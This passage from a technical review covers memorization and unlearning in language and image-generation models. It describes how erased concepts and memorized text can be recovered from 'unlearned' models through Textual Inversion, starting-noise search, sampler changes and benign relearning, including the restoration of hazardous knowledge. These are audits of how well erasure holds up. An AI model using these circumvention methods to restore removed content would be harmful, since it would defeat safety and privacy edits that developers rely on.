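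Studies also disagree about whether language models memorize rare passages differently from repeated ones, and this disagreement is harder to attribute to definitions. Huang and colleagues examined passages that seemed rare in the training data but that a large Pythia model could reproduce. They concluded that the model had not really memorized any of them from a single appearance. About half followed templates, and others were variants of common text or followed predictable patterns. Dentan and colleagues likewise found no distinct attention pattern for passages with few copies. Eichin and colleagues, however, found that such passages behave differently in training. Later updates tend to overwrite heavily repeated passages, so the model has to be trained on them again, but these updates mostly don't affect the rare ones.

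Near-copies could explain some of this, because a count of exact matches misses passages that differ only in spacing or punctuation, just as deduplication misses Webster's furniture pictures. Until someone counts near-copies of Eichin and colleagues' rare passages, it is unclear whether they form a separate kind of memory.

### Directions instead of neurons

Nearly all these searches rank neurons, heads or individual weights. But a memory could be concentrated in a single direction, meaning a particular combination of changes to many weights. Examining the weights one by one would then make the memory look distributed, just as a move northeast is in one direction but changes both the north-south and east-west positions.

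The curvature of the loss offers a way to look for such directions. After training, the average gradient is close to zero, so moving the weights a small distance $a$ along a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the average loss by about

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx\frac{a^2}{2}\,v^\top H v,\qquad v^\top Hv=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v^\top H_i v$$

where $H_i$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on example $i$, and $H$ is the average over all $n$ examples. Suppose that one direction matters a great deal to a single passage, with a curvature of 100, and not at all to the other examples. Across a million examples, its average curvature is only 0.0001. A direction that matters slightly to every example, with a curvature of 0.1 each time, has an average of 0.1. The direction that serves one passage looks a thousand times flatter.

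Removing the flattest directions from the weights should therefore erase individual memories before it harms abilities the model uses constantly. Unlike NeMo or Wanda, this method wouldn't need a list of memorized passages. But it could also erase rare facts and unusual skills, which matter to few examples too and could look just as flat. Curvature averaged over the data can separate memories as a group from shared abilities, but it can't match individual memories to directions.

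This sense of "local" doesn't match any of the four claims about diffusion models. An image might be stored in a few directions even if no small set of weights contains it. In that case, failing to find such a set with Wanda would not be evidence against compact storage. The pruning tests on Stable Diffusion do not address this possibility.

### How far the parallel goes

Researchers have planted text in known weights of language models, and also in one of two otherwise similar models. The diffusion experiments described so far plant pictures without controlling which weights store them. Even the rank-1 corrections in *From Gist to Verbatim* covered most of the network.

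Chang and colleagues' design should transfer fairly easily to diffusion models. A researcher could choose 1 percent of the weights in one U-Net block, fine-tune only those until the model reproduces a new picture from its caption, and check whether Wanda selects them. A version for NeMo would fine-tune value-layer neurons instead. Restoring the chosen weights to their original values would recover a model that was never trained on the picture, and running DoRI on it would supply the missing control. This experiment would show whether the tools can detect a picture that is stored locally, but not where ordinary training stores pictures.

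Some comparisons with language models are misleading because a language model adds each token to its own input, so the text it has already recited helps trigger the rest. An early wrong token can derail the whole passage, and the usual measure, an exact match, exaggerates the effect. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 0.999, and errors are independent, it recites 50 tokens correctly 95 percent of the time. At 0.95 per token, it does so only 8 percent of the time, although it can still predict almost all of the tokens. Eichin and colleagues observed a similar gap during training. Their models could predict over 80 percent of the tokens in memorized passages well before they could recite many of those passages in full.

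A diffusion model works on the whole picture at each of its roughly 50 steps. An error in one region need not spoil the others, and later steps can correct it. The SSCD score also tolerates small differences. Preventing replication by this measure should therefore take a larger change to the output than breaking an exact match, which makes NeMo's drop from 0.83 to 0.09 more impressive than a similar drop in recited tokens. However, a memorized image starts to take shape at the first step, so blocking the caption's signal there can prevent the copy even if the weights still contain everything needed to draw it.

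The prompt also enters the two models differently. In Stable Diffusion, it comes from a separate encoder through cross-attention, so researchers can locate the boundary between the prompt and the image network. In a language model, the prompt and the recited passage go through the same layers and weights. An early attention head might recognize the passage, supply part of it, or do both, and switching it off would stop the recitation in all three cases.

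Huang and colleagues' transplants come closest to separating these roles, because they test whether a layer's weights add anything that the twin model lacks. The same test would be possible with two diffusion models, only one of which was trained on a planted picture. A researcher would start both models from the same noise and caption, copy activations at one block from the model trained on the picture into its twin, and compare the effect of copying the block's input with that of copying its output. If copying the input were enough to make the twin reproduce the picture's details, the block could be using general image-generation ability. If only copying the output did so, the block's own weights would have supplied something about the picture.

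## What this means for unlearning

Claiming that a model has unlearned something means claiming that it now behaves like a model that was never trained on it. Training that second model usually costs too much, so most audits try to recover the deleted content instead. Some change only the model's input, as DoRI does, while others retrain the model a little. In either case, if the test itself supplied the content, recovering it doesn't show that the model retained it.

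### Erased concepts

Most audits of image models concern concept erasure, which has a broader target than a single photograph. Kowalczuk and colleagues give the example of a memorized picture of a car. Removing that memory should leave the model able to draw cars in general, but erasing the concept should stop it from drawing any car. The broader target makes erasure harder to test, because a model without the concept of a church might still assemble one from towers and arched windows, while it is unlikely to assemble a particular photograph by chance.

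Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tested seven erasure methods, including ESD and Concept Ablation, on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used an existing technique, Textual Inversion, which adds a made-up word to a frozen model's vocabulary and adjusts only that word's vector to fit a few example pictures. Textual Inversion uses the same loss as DoRI, but it adjusts 768 numbers before the text encoder instead of all 59,136 numbers after it.

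Pham and colleagues tried this on ten kinds of object. An image classifier recognized the right object in 77.9 percent of the unmodified model's pictures. After erasure, the averages for the seven methods ranged from almost zero to 28.6 percent, and the learned words raised them to between 40.3 and 79.5 percent. The researchers conclude that all seven methods can be circumvented, which is true of the averages but not of every object. With Forget-Me-Not, one of the seven, the classifier recognized no churches or English springer spaniels even with the learned words.

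They also included a control that the DoRI experiments lack. They trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training data. Textual Inversion worked significantly worse for a digit that was missing from the training data. This supports their claim that the erased models had retained the concepts, although a result for digits in a small model may not hold for concepts such as churches in Stable Diffusion.

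The example pictures still contribute to the result, so the search evidently did more than undo the erasure. When Pham and colleagues asked 50 people to judge artistic styles, the participants rated the recovered pictures as closer to the artist's style than the unmodified model's pictures were.

### Searching the starting noise

In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025) searched for starting noise that would make an erased model reproduce a given picture without changing the prompt. They tested nine erasure methods on six concepts and found such noise for all of them. They also found several widely separated noise arrays for the same picture, much as Kowalczuk and colleagues found scattered text embeddings.

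This test supplies even more information than DoRI. Stable Diffusion's starting noise has 16,384 numbers, exactly as many as the compressed image, so it could specify the whole picture. Rusanovsky and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking that the noise was about as likely as the noise they recovered for ordinary photographs. They measured this with the negative log-likelihood, which for noise $z$ with $n$ numbers is

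$$\text{NLL}(z)=\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2+\tfrac n2\ln(2\pi)$$

The second term is constant, so the score depends only on the length of $z$. The direction of a noise array could encode a photograph even if its length is ordinary, and the norm limit in DoRI failed for the same reason.

The recovered noise is also unusual by this measure. In one example, the average scores for erased and ordinary pictures were both between 24,400 and 24,900. Random noise averages about 23,300, with a standard deviation of 91, so even the lower score is about 12 standard deviations above the random average. A user drawing noise at random would practically never get such a score.

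Rusanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that inversion may seem too powerful for the task. To test this, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and searched for noise that would reproduce the result. The reconstruction was poor, so the method can't reproduce every image. But a scrambled church is much stranger than an ordinary photograph of a building the model has never seen, which is the case that matters for unlearning. Rusanovsky and colleagues also define memory to include pictures that the model can generate but never trained on. Their results are good evidence that erased models can still generate such pictures, but not that any particular training image survives.

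### Several tests on the same models

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compares several tests on seven erasure methods, using ten objects and three artistic styles. It distinguishes between methods that steer the model away from a concept and methods that destroy the model's ability to draw it, which correspond roughly to suppression and removal.

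In one test, the original model performs the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model finishes the picture. The test needs no optimization, and the partial image gives the erased model only a rough, noisy outline. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier detected the concept.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Textual Inversion | Finishing a partial image | Unrelated concepts |
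|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

UCE, ESD-x and RECE change only the cross-attention layers, where text enters the network, and Textual Inversion reversed these three most easily. ESD-x and ESD-u offer the best comparison because they use the same training objective on different layers. ESD-u changes layers outside cross-attention, and Textual Inversion recovered the concept from it about half as often as from ESD-x. The two models did almost equally well on unrelated concepts, so general damage can't explain the difference. This suggests that edits where text enters mainly block access to the concept, which fits the earlier explanation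 of why DoRI overcomes NeMo so quickly.

The last three methods in the table resist Textual Inversion much better, but they do more harm to unrelated concepts. Some of their resistance may come from that harm, because a damaged model is harder to steer toward anything. Running Textual Inversion for unrelated concepts on the same models would help show how much.

STEREO is the method in this group most similar to adversarial fine-tuning, since it also searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them. It resisted Textual Inversion, but the concept appeared in a fifth of the pictures that the original model started and the STEREO-trained model finished. Kowalczuk and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model with searched embeddings and further training. A useful additional test would be to have the original model begin a memorized photograph and the fine-tuned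 model finish it. As a control, the fine-tuned model could also finish ordinary photographs, each mixed with noise until it was as unclear as the partial copy.

Changing the sampler can also bring back an erased concept. With a deterministic sampler, ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE rarely produced the erased concept from its name. With a common sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, the rate rose to between 13 and 20 percent. More noise raised it to 28 percent for ESD-u and 31 percent for ESD-x, though these two figures are inflated because the researchers ran the noisier test several times and kept the picture that best matched the concept. Still, neither the prompt nor the noise describes what an erased concept, such as a church, looks like, so that information must have come from the model.

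In the conference version, Lu and colleagues added a test in which a classifier trained to recognize the concept steers the denoising. It recovered concepts that other tests had missed. But the classifier already encodes what the concept looks like, so the result is open to the same objection as DoRI. The researchers recommend using several tests, because a model that passes one may fail another. This is sensible, but more tests also make it more likely that a model fails one by chance, so the false-positive rate of each test needs to be measured.

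### Relearning from harmless data

Pham and colleagues ruled out tests that change the weights because anyone could put a concept back by fine-tuning the model on pictures of it. Such a test would show little, since the model might relearn the concept from the pictures. Retraining is much more informative if the new data doesn't contain the deleted concept.

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used this idea to audit language models and called it benign relearning. In one experiment, they trained a model to recite an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel, then made it unlearn the excerpt. They next fine-tuned it on general facts about the characters, with no text from the excerpt. The model then completed passages from the book much more accurately than it had after unlearning, sometimes word for word. That wording could not have come from the facts, so it must have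 remained in the weights.

The same pattern appeared with the invented writers in TOFU. After relearning from other questions and answers about the writers, the model could name books that were missing from the new data. It did so over 70 percent of the time after light unlearning, but less often after more unlearning. In a third experiment, the model had unlearned hazardous knowledge, and relearning from general public information restored much of the quality of its answers. This evidence is a little weaker, because a model might work out some answers from the new information instead of recalling them.

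Hu and colleagues studied why relearning works by training a model on lists of common names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared repeatedly. They made it unlearn the lists, then retrained it on text that stopped at "Anthony". If the pair had appeared seven times in the original data, the model produced "Mark" next in every test after 17 steps. It did so 23 percent of the time if the pair had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them. If something similar happens in image models, photographs with many duplicates in the training data may be the easiest to relearn.

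Benign relearning changes the model, but for verbatim content it is in some ways a better test than DoRI because it doesn't use the target.

| Test | What the tester changes | What the tester supplies | Could a model that never had the content pass as having it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoRI | Text embedding | The target photograph, through the loss | Yes, with enough steps |
| Textual Inversion | One word vector | Example pictures of the concept | Sometimes, but less easily |
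| Noise inversion | Starting noise | The target picture | Probably |
| Finishing a partial image | The picture after a few steps | A rough outline | Not measured |
| Extra noise | The sampler | Nothing beyond the prompt | Unlikely |
| Benign relearning | Weights | Related data without the answer | Very unlikely for long verbatim text |

A failed attempt at relearning proves less than a successful one, because other data might have worked. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) examined which data works best. In an earlier benchmark, data on the same topic as the deleted content had appeared most effective, but the datasets differed in size, so some models received more training steps than others. When Yoon and colleagues trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and took the best result along the way, most of the advantage disappeared. For the Harry Potter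 questions, meaningless filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more. To measure similarity of form, they counted the fewest single-character changes, $d$, that turn one string into another:

$$\text{Sim}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

In an experiment using TOFU, a model unlearned ten writers, was retrained on one of two sets of questions, and was then asked for a writer's full name, given their place and date of birth. The first set contained other questions about the same writers. The second contained requests for the full names of different writers, so its wording was closer to the test questions, with an average similarity of 0.45 against 0.23 for the first. The second set restored the missing names far more effectively with all three unlearning methods. In one comparison, it needed only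 a few updates, while the first set restored none of the names.

This is surprising because the first set could contain the answers. One of its examples gives a target writer's full name along with his birthplace. Yet seeing the name helped the model less than practicing the same kind of question about someone else. Unlearning therefore seems to have suppressed access to the names by discouraging a type of answer, "The author's full name is...", and practice with other names led the model to give that type of answer again.

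Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to rewrite the questions in many forms before unlearning. This made relearning less effective and reduced the damage to the rest of the model. The method resembles adversarial fine-tuning, which also trains on many inputs for each piece of content, but it varies the wording instead of searching for triggers.

The finding also suggests that a harder relearning test of adversarial fine-tuning would use images whose captions and layouts resemble those of the removed images. For a memorized podcast cover, these could be other podcast covers that were not in the original training set.

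*Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) calls it "short-term forgetting" when a diffusion model can quickly recover an erased concept, and gives ESD as an example. The proper comparison, as with DoRI, would be a model that never learned the concept.

### Does the location help?

Unlearning may fail because it changes the wrong part of a model, but the evidence is mixed on whether locating the right part helps. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) studied methods that locate facts in language models by measuring how much each component affects the answer. Researchers often check such methods by editing the component they find and seeing whether the answer changes. The paper argues that this check isn't enough, since the edit might work equally well or better elsewhere. In its experiments, the layers that looked most important for a fact were not reliably the best ones to edit.

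The same criticism applies to NeMo and Wanda, because the evidence for them is also mainly successful edits. Even NeMo's random-neuron control doesn't show that the neurons NeMo selects are the best place to intervene.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that a component's effect on the output is a poor guide to where to edit. In their experiments, editing components chosen this way often did no better than updating the whole model. They argue that this approach tends to find components that extract an answer and put it into words, and many facts share those components. Blocking the extraction leaves the fact in the model's internal representation, where a different kind of question may still retrieve it.

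They looked instead for the layers that retrieve the fact. They trained simple classifiers to predict the sports of 1,567 athletes from the activations at each layer. The model was presumably adding information about the sport at the layers where accuracy rose sharply. For more varied facts, they first found the components that directly affected the answer, then traced back to the fully connected layers that fed them.

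The researchers then trained three language models with 7 to 9 billion weights to give different answers, changing only the chosen components. They changed the same number of weights for each method of locating facts, so edit size could not explain the results. To check whether the original facts had survived, the researchers asked multiple-choice questions and retrained each model on half of the original facts to see whether the other half returned. For facts about individual athletes, edits to the retrieval layers were more robust than the others on both tests.

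When the task was to change every athlete in one sport, most choices of where to edit did about equally well. The relearning test may be less informative here because all the edited athletes originally played the same sport, so a model retrained on half of them could learn one rule that also restores the rest.

The two papers are compatible, because the first found that one common way of locating facts did not identify the best place to edit, and the second found a different way that helped. The results for LACUNA's planted memories also suggest that correct locations make unlearning more robust. For image models, this would mean looking beyond the cross-attention layers for the point where the network starts to supply details of a particular photograph, then restricting adversarial fine-tuning to the layers around it. However, facts such as an athlete's sport are much simpler than photographs,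 and Guo and colleagues had to do part of the localization by hand.

### Making memorization local during training

A developer could avoid the search by deciding before training where the model will store certain content. In 2024, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which restricts which weights each piece of training data can change. After training, the developer can delete the part of the network assigned to the unwanted data. In one demonstration, they trained a very simple image model to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits so that one half of its internal code represented 0 to 4 and the other half 5 to 9.

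*Memorization Sinks* tested a version of this idea on language models. It divided the neurons in each fully connected layer into two groups. Text that appeared repeatedly could change only the weights of the "memorization" neurons, and all other text could change only the weights of the rest. The resulting model predicted new text worse than a normally trained one, because most of the network could not learn general skills from the repeated text.

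Deleting the memorization neurons made the model even worse, and the damage grew as training went on. Each group of neurons learned only from its own data, but both were always active, so the general neurons came to rely on the memorization neurons. The researchers proved this for a small linear network, where deleting the memorization neuron does not produce the model that training without the memorized example would have. Confining content to known weights is therefore not enough to make it cleanly removable. The researchers found these problems in their own version of gradient routing, and other designs might avoid them.

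Their alternative, MemSinks, trains a shared group of neurons on all the data and gives each text an additional set of "sink" neurons. In the main small-scale experiment, 70 percent of the neurons in each fully connected layer were shared and the other 30 percent were the pool of sinks. Each text's ID number determined which 30 percent of the pool was active when the model trained on that text. Repeated copies of a text have the same number, so they always activate the same sinks. The developer switches off the whole pool before using the model.

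In ordinary training, a model partly learns a repeated text each time it appears, then partly forgets it while training on other data. The sinks for that text are inactive for most other data, so they retain what they have learned. Once they reproduce the text well, the shared neurons have less error to correct, so training pushes them less to memorize it. The shared neurons also can't come to depend on any particular sink, because the set of active sinks keeps changing.

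The researchers trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on general web text and some repeated short children's stories. After normal training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models still predicted new stories about as well as normally trained models, or better than models trained without the repetition.

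This result is promising but falls short of removal. Up to half of the gap remained, so the shared neurons had probably stored part of the stories. The researchers have not tested whether adversarial prompts can extract the stories, and the method did more damage in smaller models. Each sink also serves many texts, because there are far fewer sinks than texts, so a developer can switch off all the memories together but could not easily delete just one on request.

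A version of MemSinks for diffusion models would have to detect when two pictures are copies. MemSinks still worked when up to 10 percent of the repeated texts had inconsistent identification numbers, but it worked much less well at 50 percent. Template images, such as Webster's furniture pictures, would be difficult because a system that gives each picture its own number would spread the furniture across different sinks, and the shared neurons would be trained on it every time.

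A developer who can identify the copies may find it simpler to delete them before training, as the developers of Stable Diffusion v2 did. MemSinks is more useful when repetition helps the model learn a subject properly, for example when a developer repeats a small collection of medical images. Duplicates in web collections, such as hundreds of copies of a podcast cover, are rarely there for that purpose.

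The work also offers some evidence about ordinary training. The researchers trained one model on repeated stories and another on stories followed by repeated strings of random tokens, then tried to delete each kind of memory. They could erase the random strings with relatively little damage to the model, but the repeated stories were harder to remove and erasing them did more damage. They also proved that, in a simplified network, training is biased toward reusing general features for memorization even when the two could be kept separate.

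That seems to contradict the theory of Zhang and colleagues, in which a duplicated image can occupy its own column of weights. Both results are for very small networks and rest on different assumptions, so neither settles what happens in Stable Diffusion. A memorized photograph probably combines both cases. The model can draw a face or a sofa using general features, but the exact folds in a particular shirt are closer to a random string. If so, the general parts would be hard to delete without harming the model, while the details that make the picture a copy might be easier to separate.

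### Two court rulings

In November 2025, two courts reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court of England and Wales held that Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" under UK copyright law because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works. Getty had argued that the model was an infringing copy if making it had involved copying. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, so the outcome did not depend on whether the model had memorized particular photographs. Getty later got permission to appeal the ruling on infringing copies.

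A week after the English judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled in *GEMA v OpenAI* on nine German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the models' parameters and that this was itself a reproduction, even if the parameters represented the text only as probabilities. The judgment was open to appeal when issued. Under this reasoning, it would not matter whether a copy was local or distributed. A claimant could use DoRI to argue that a pruned model still contains a photograph, but the developer could reply that the search had supplied part of the picture. The developer would find it harder to dismiss a copy that an ordinary caption produced, or one that returned after harmless retraining.
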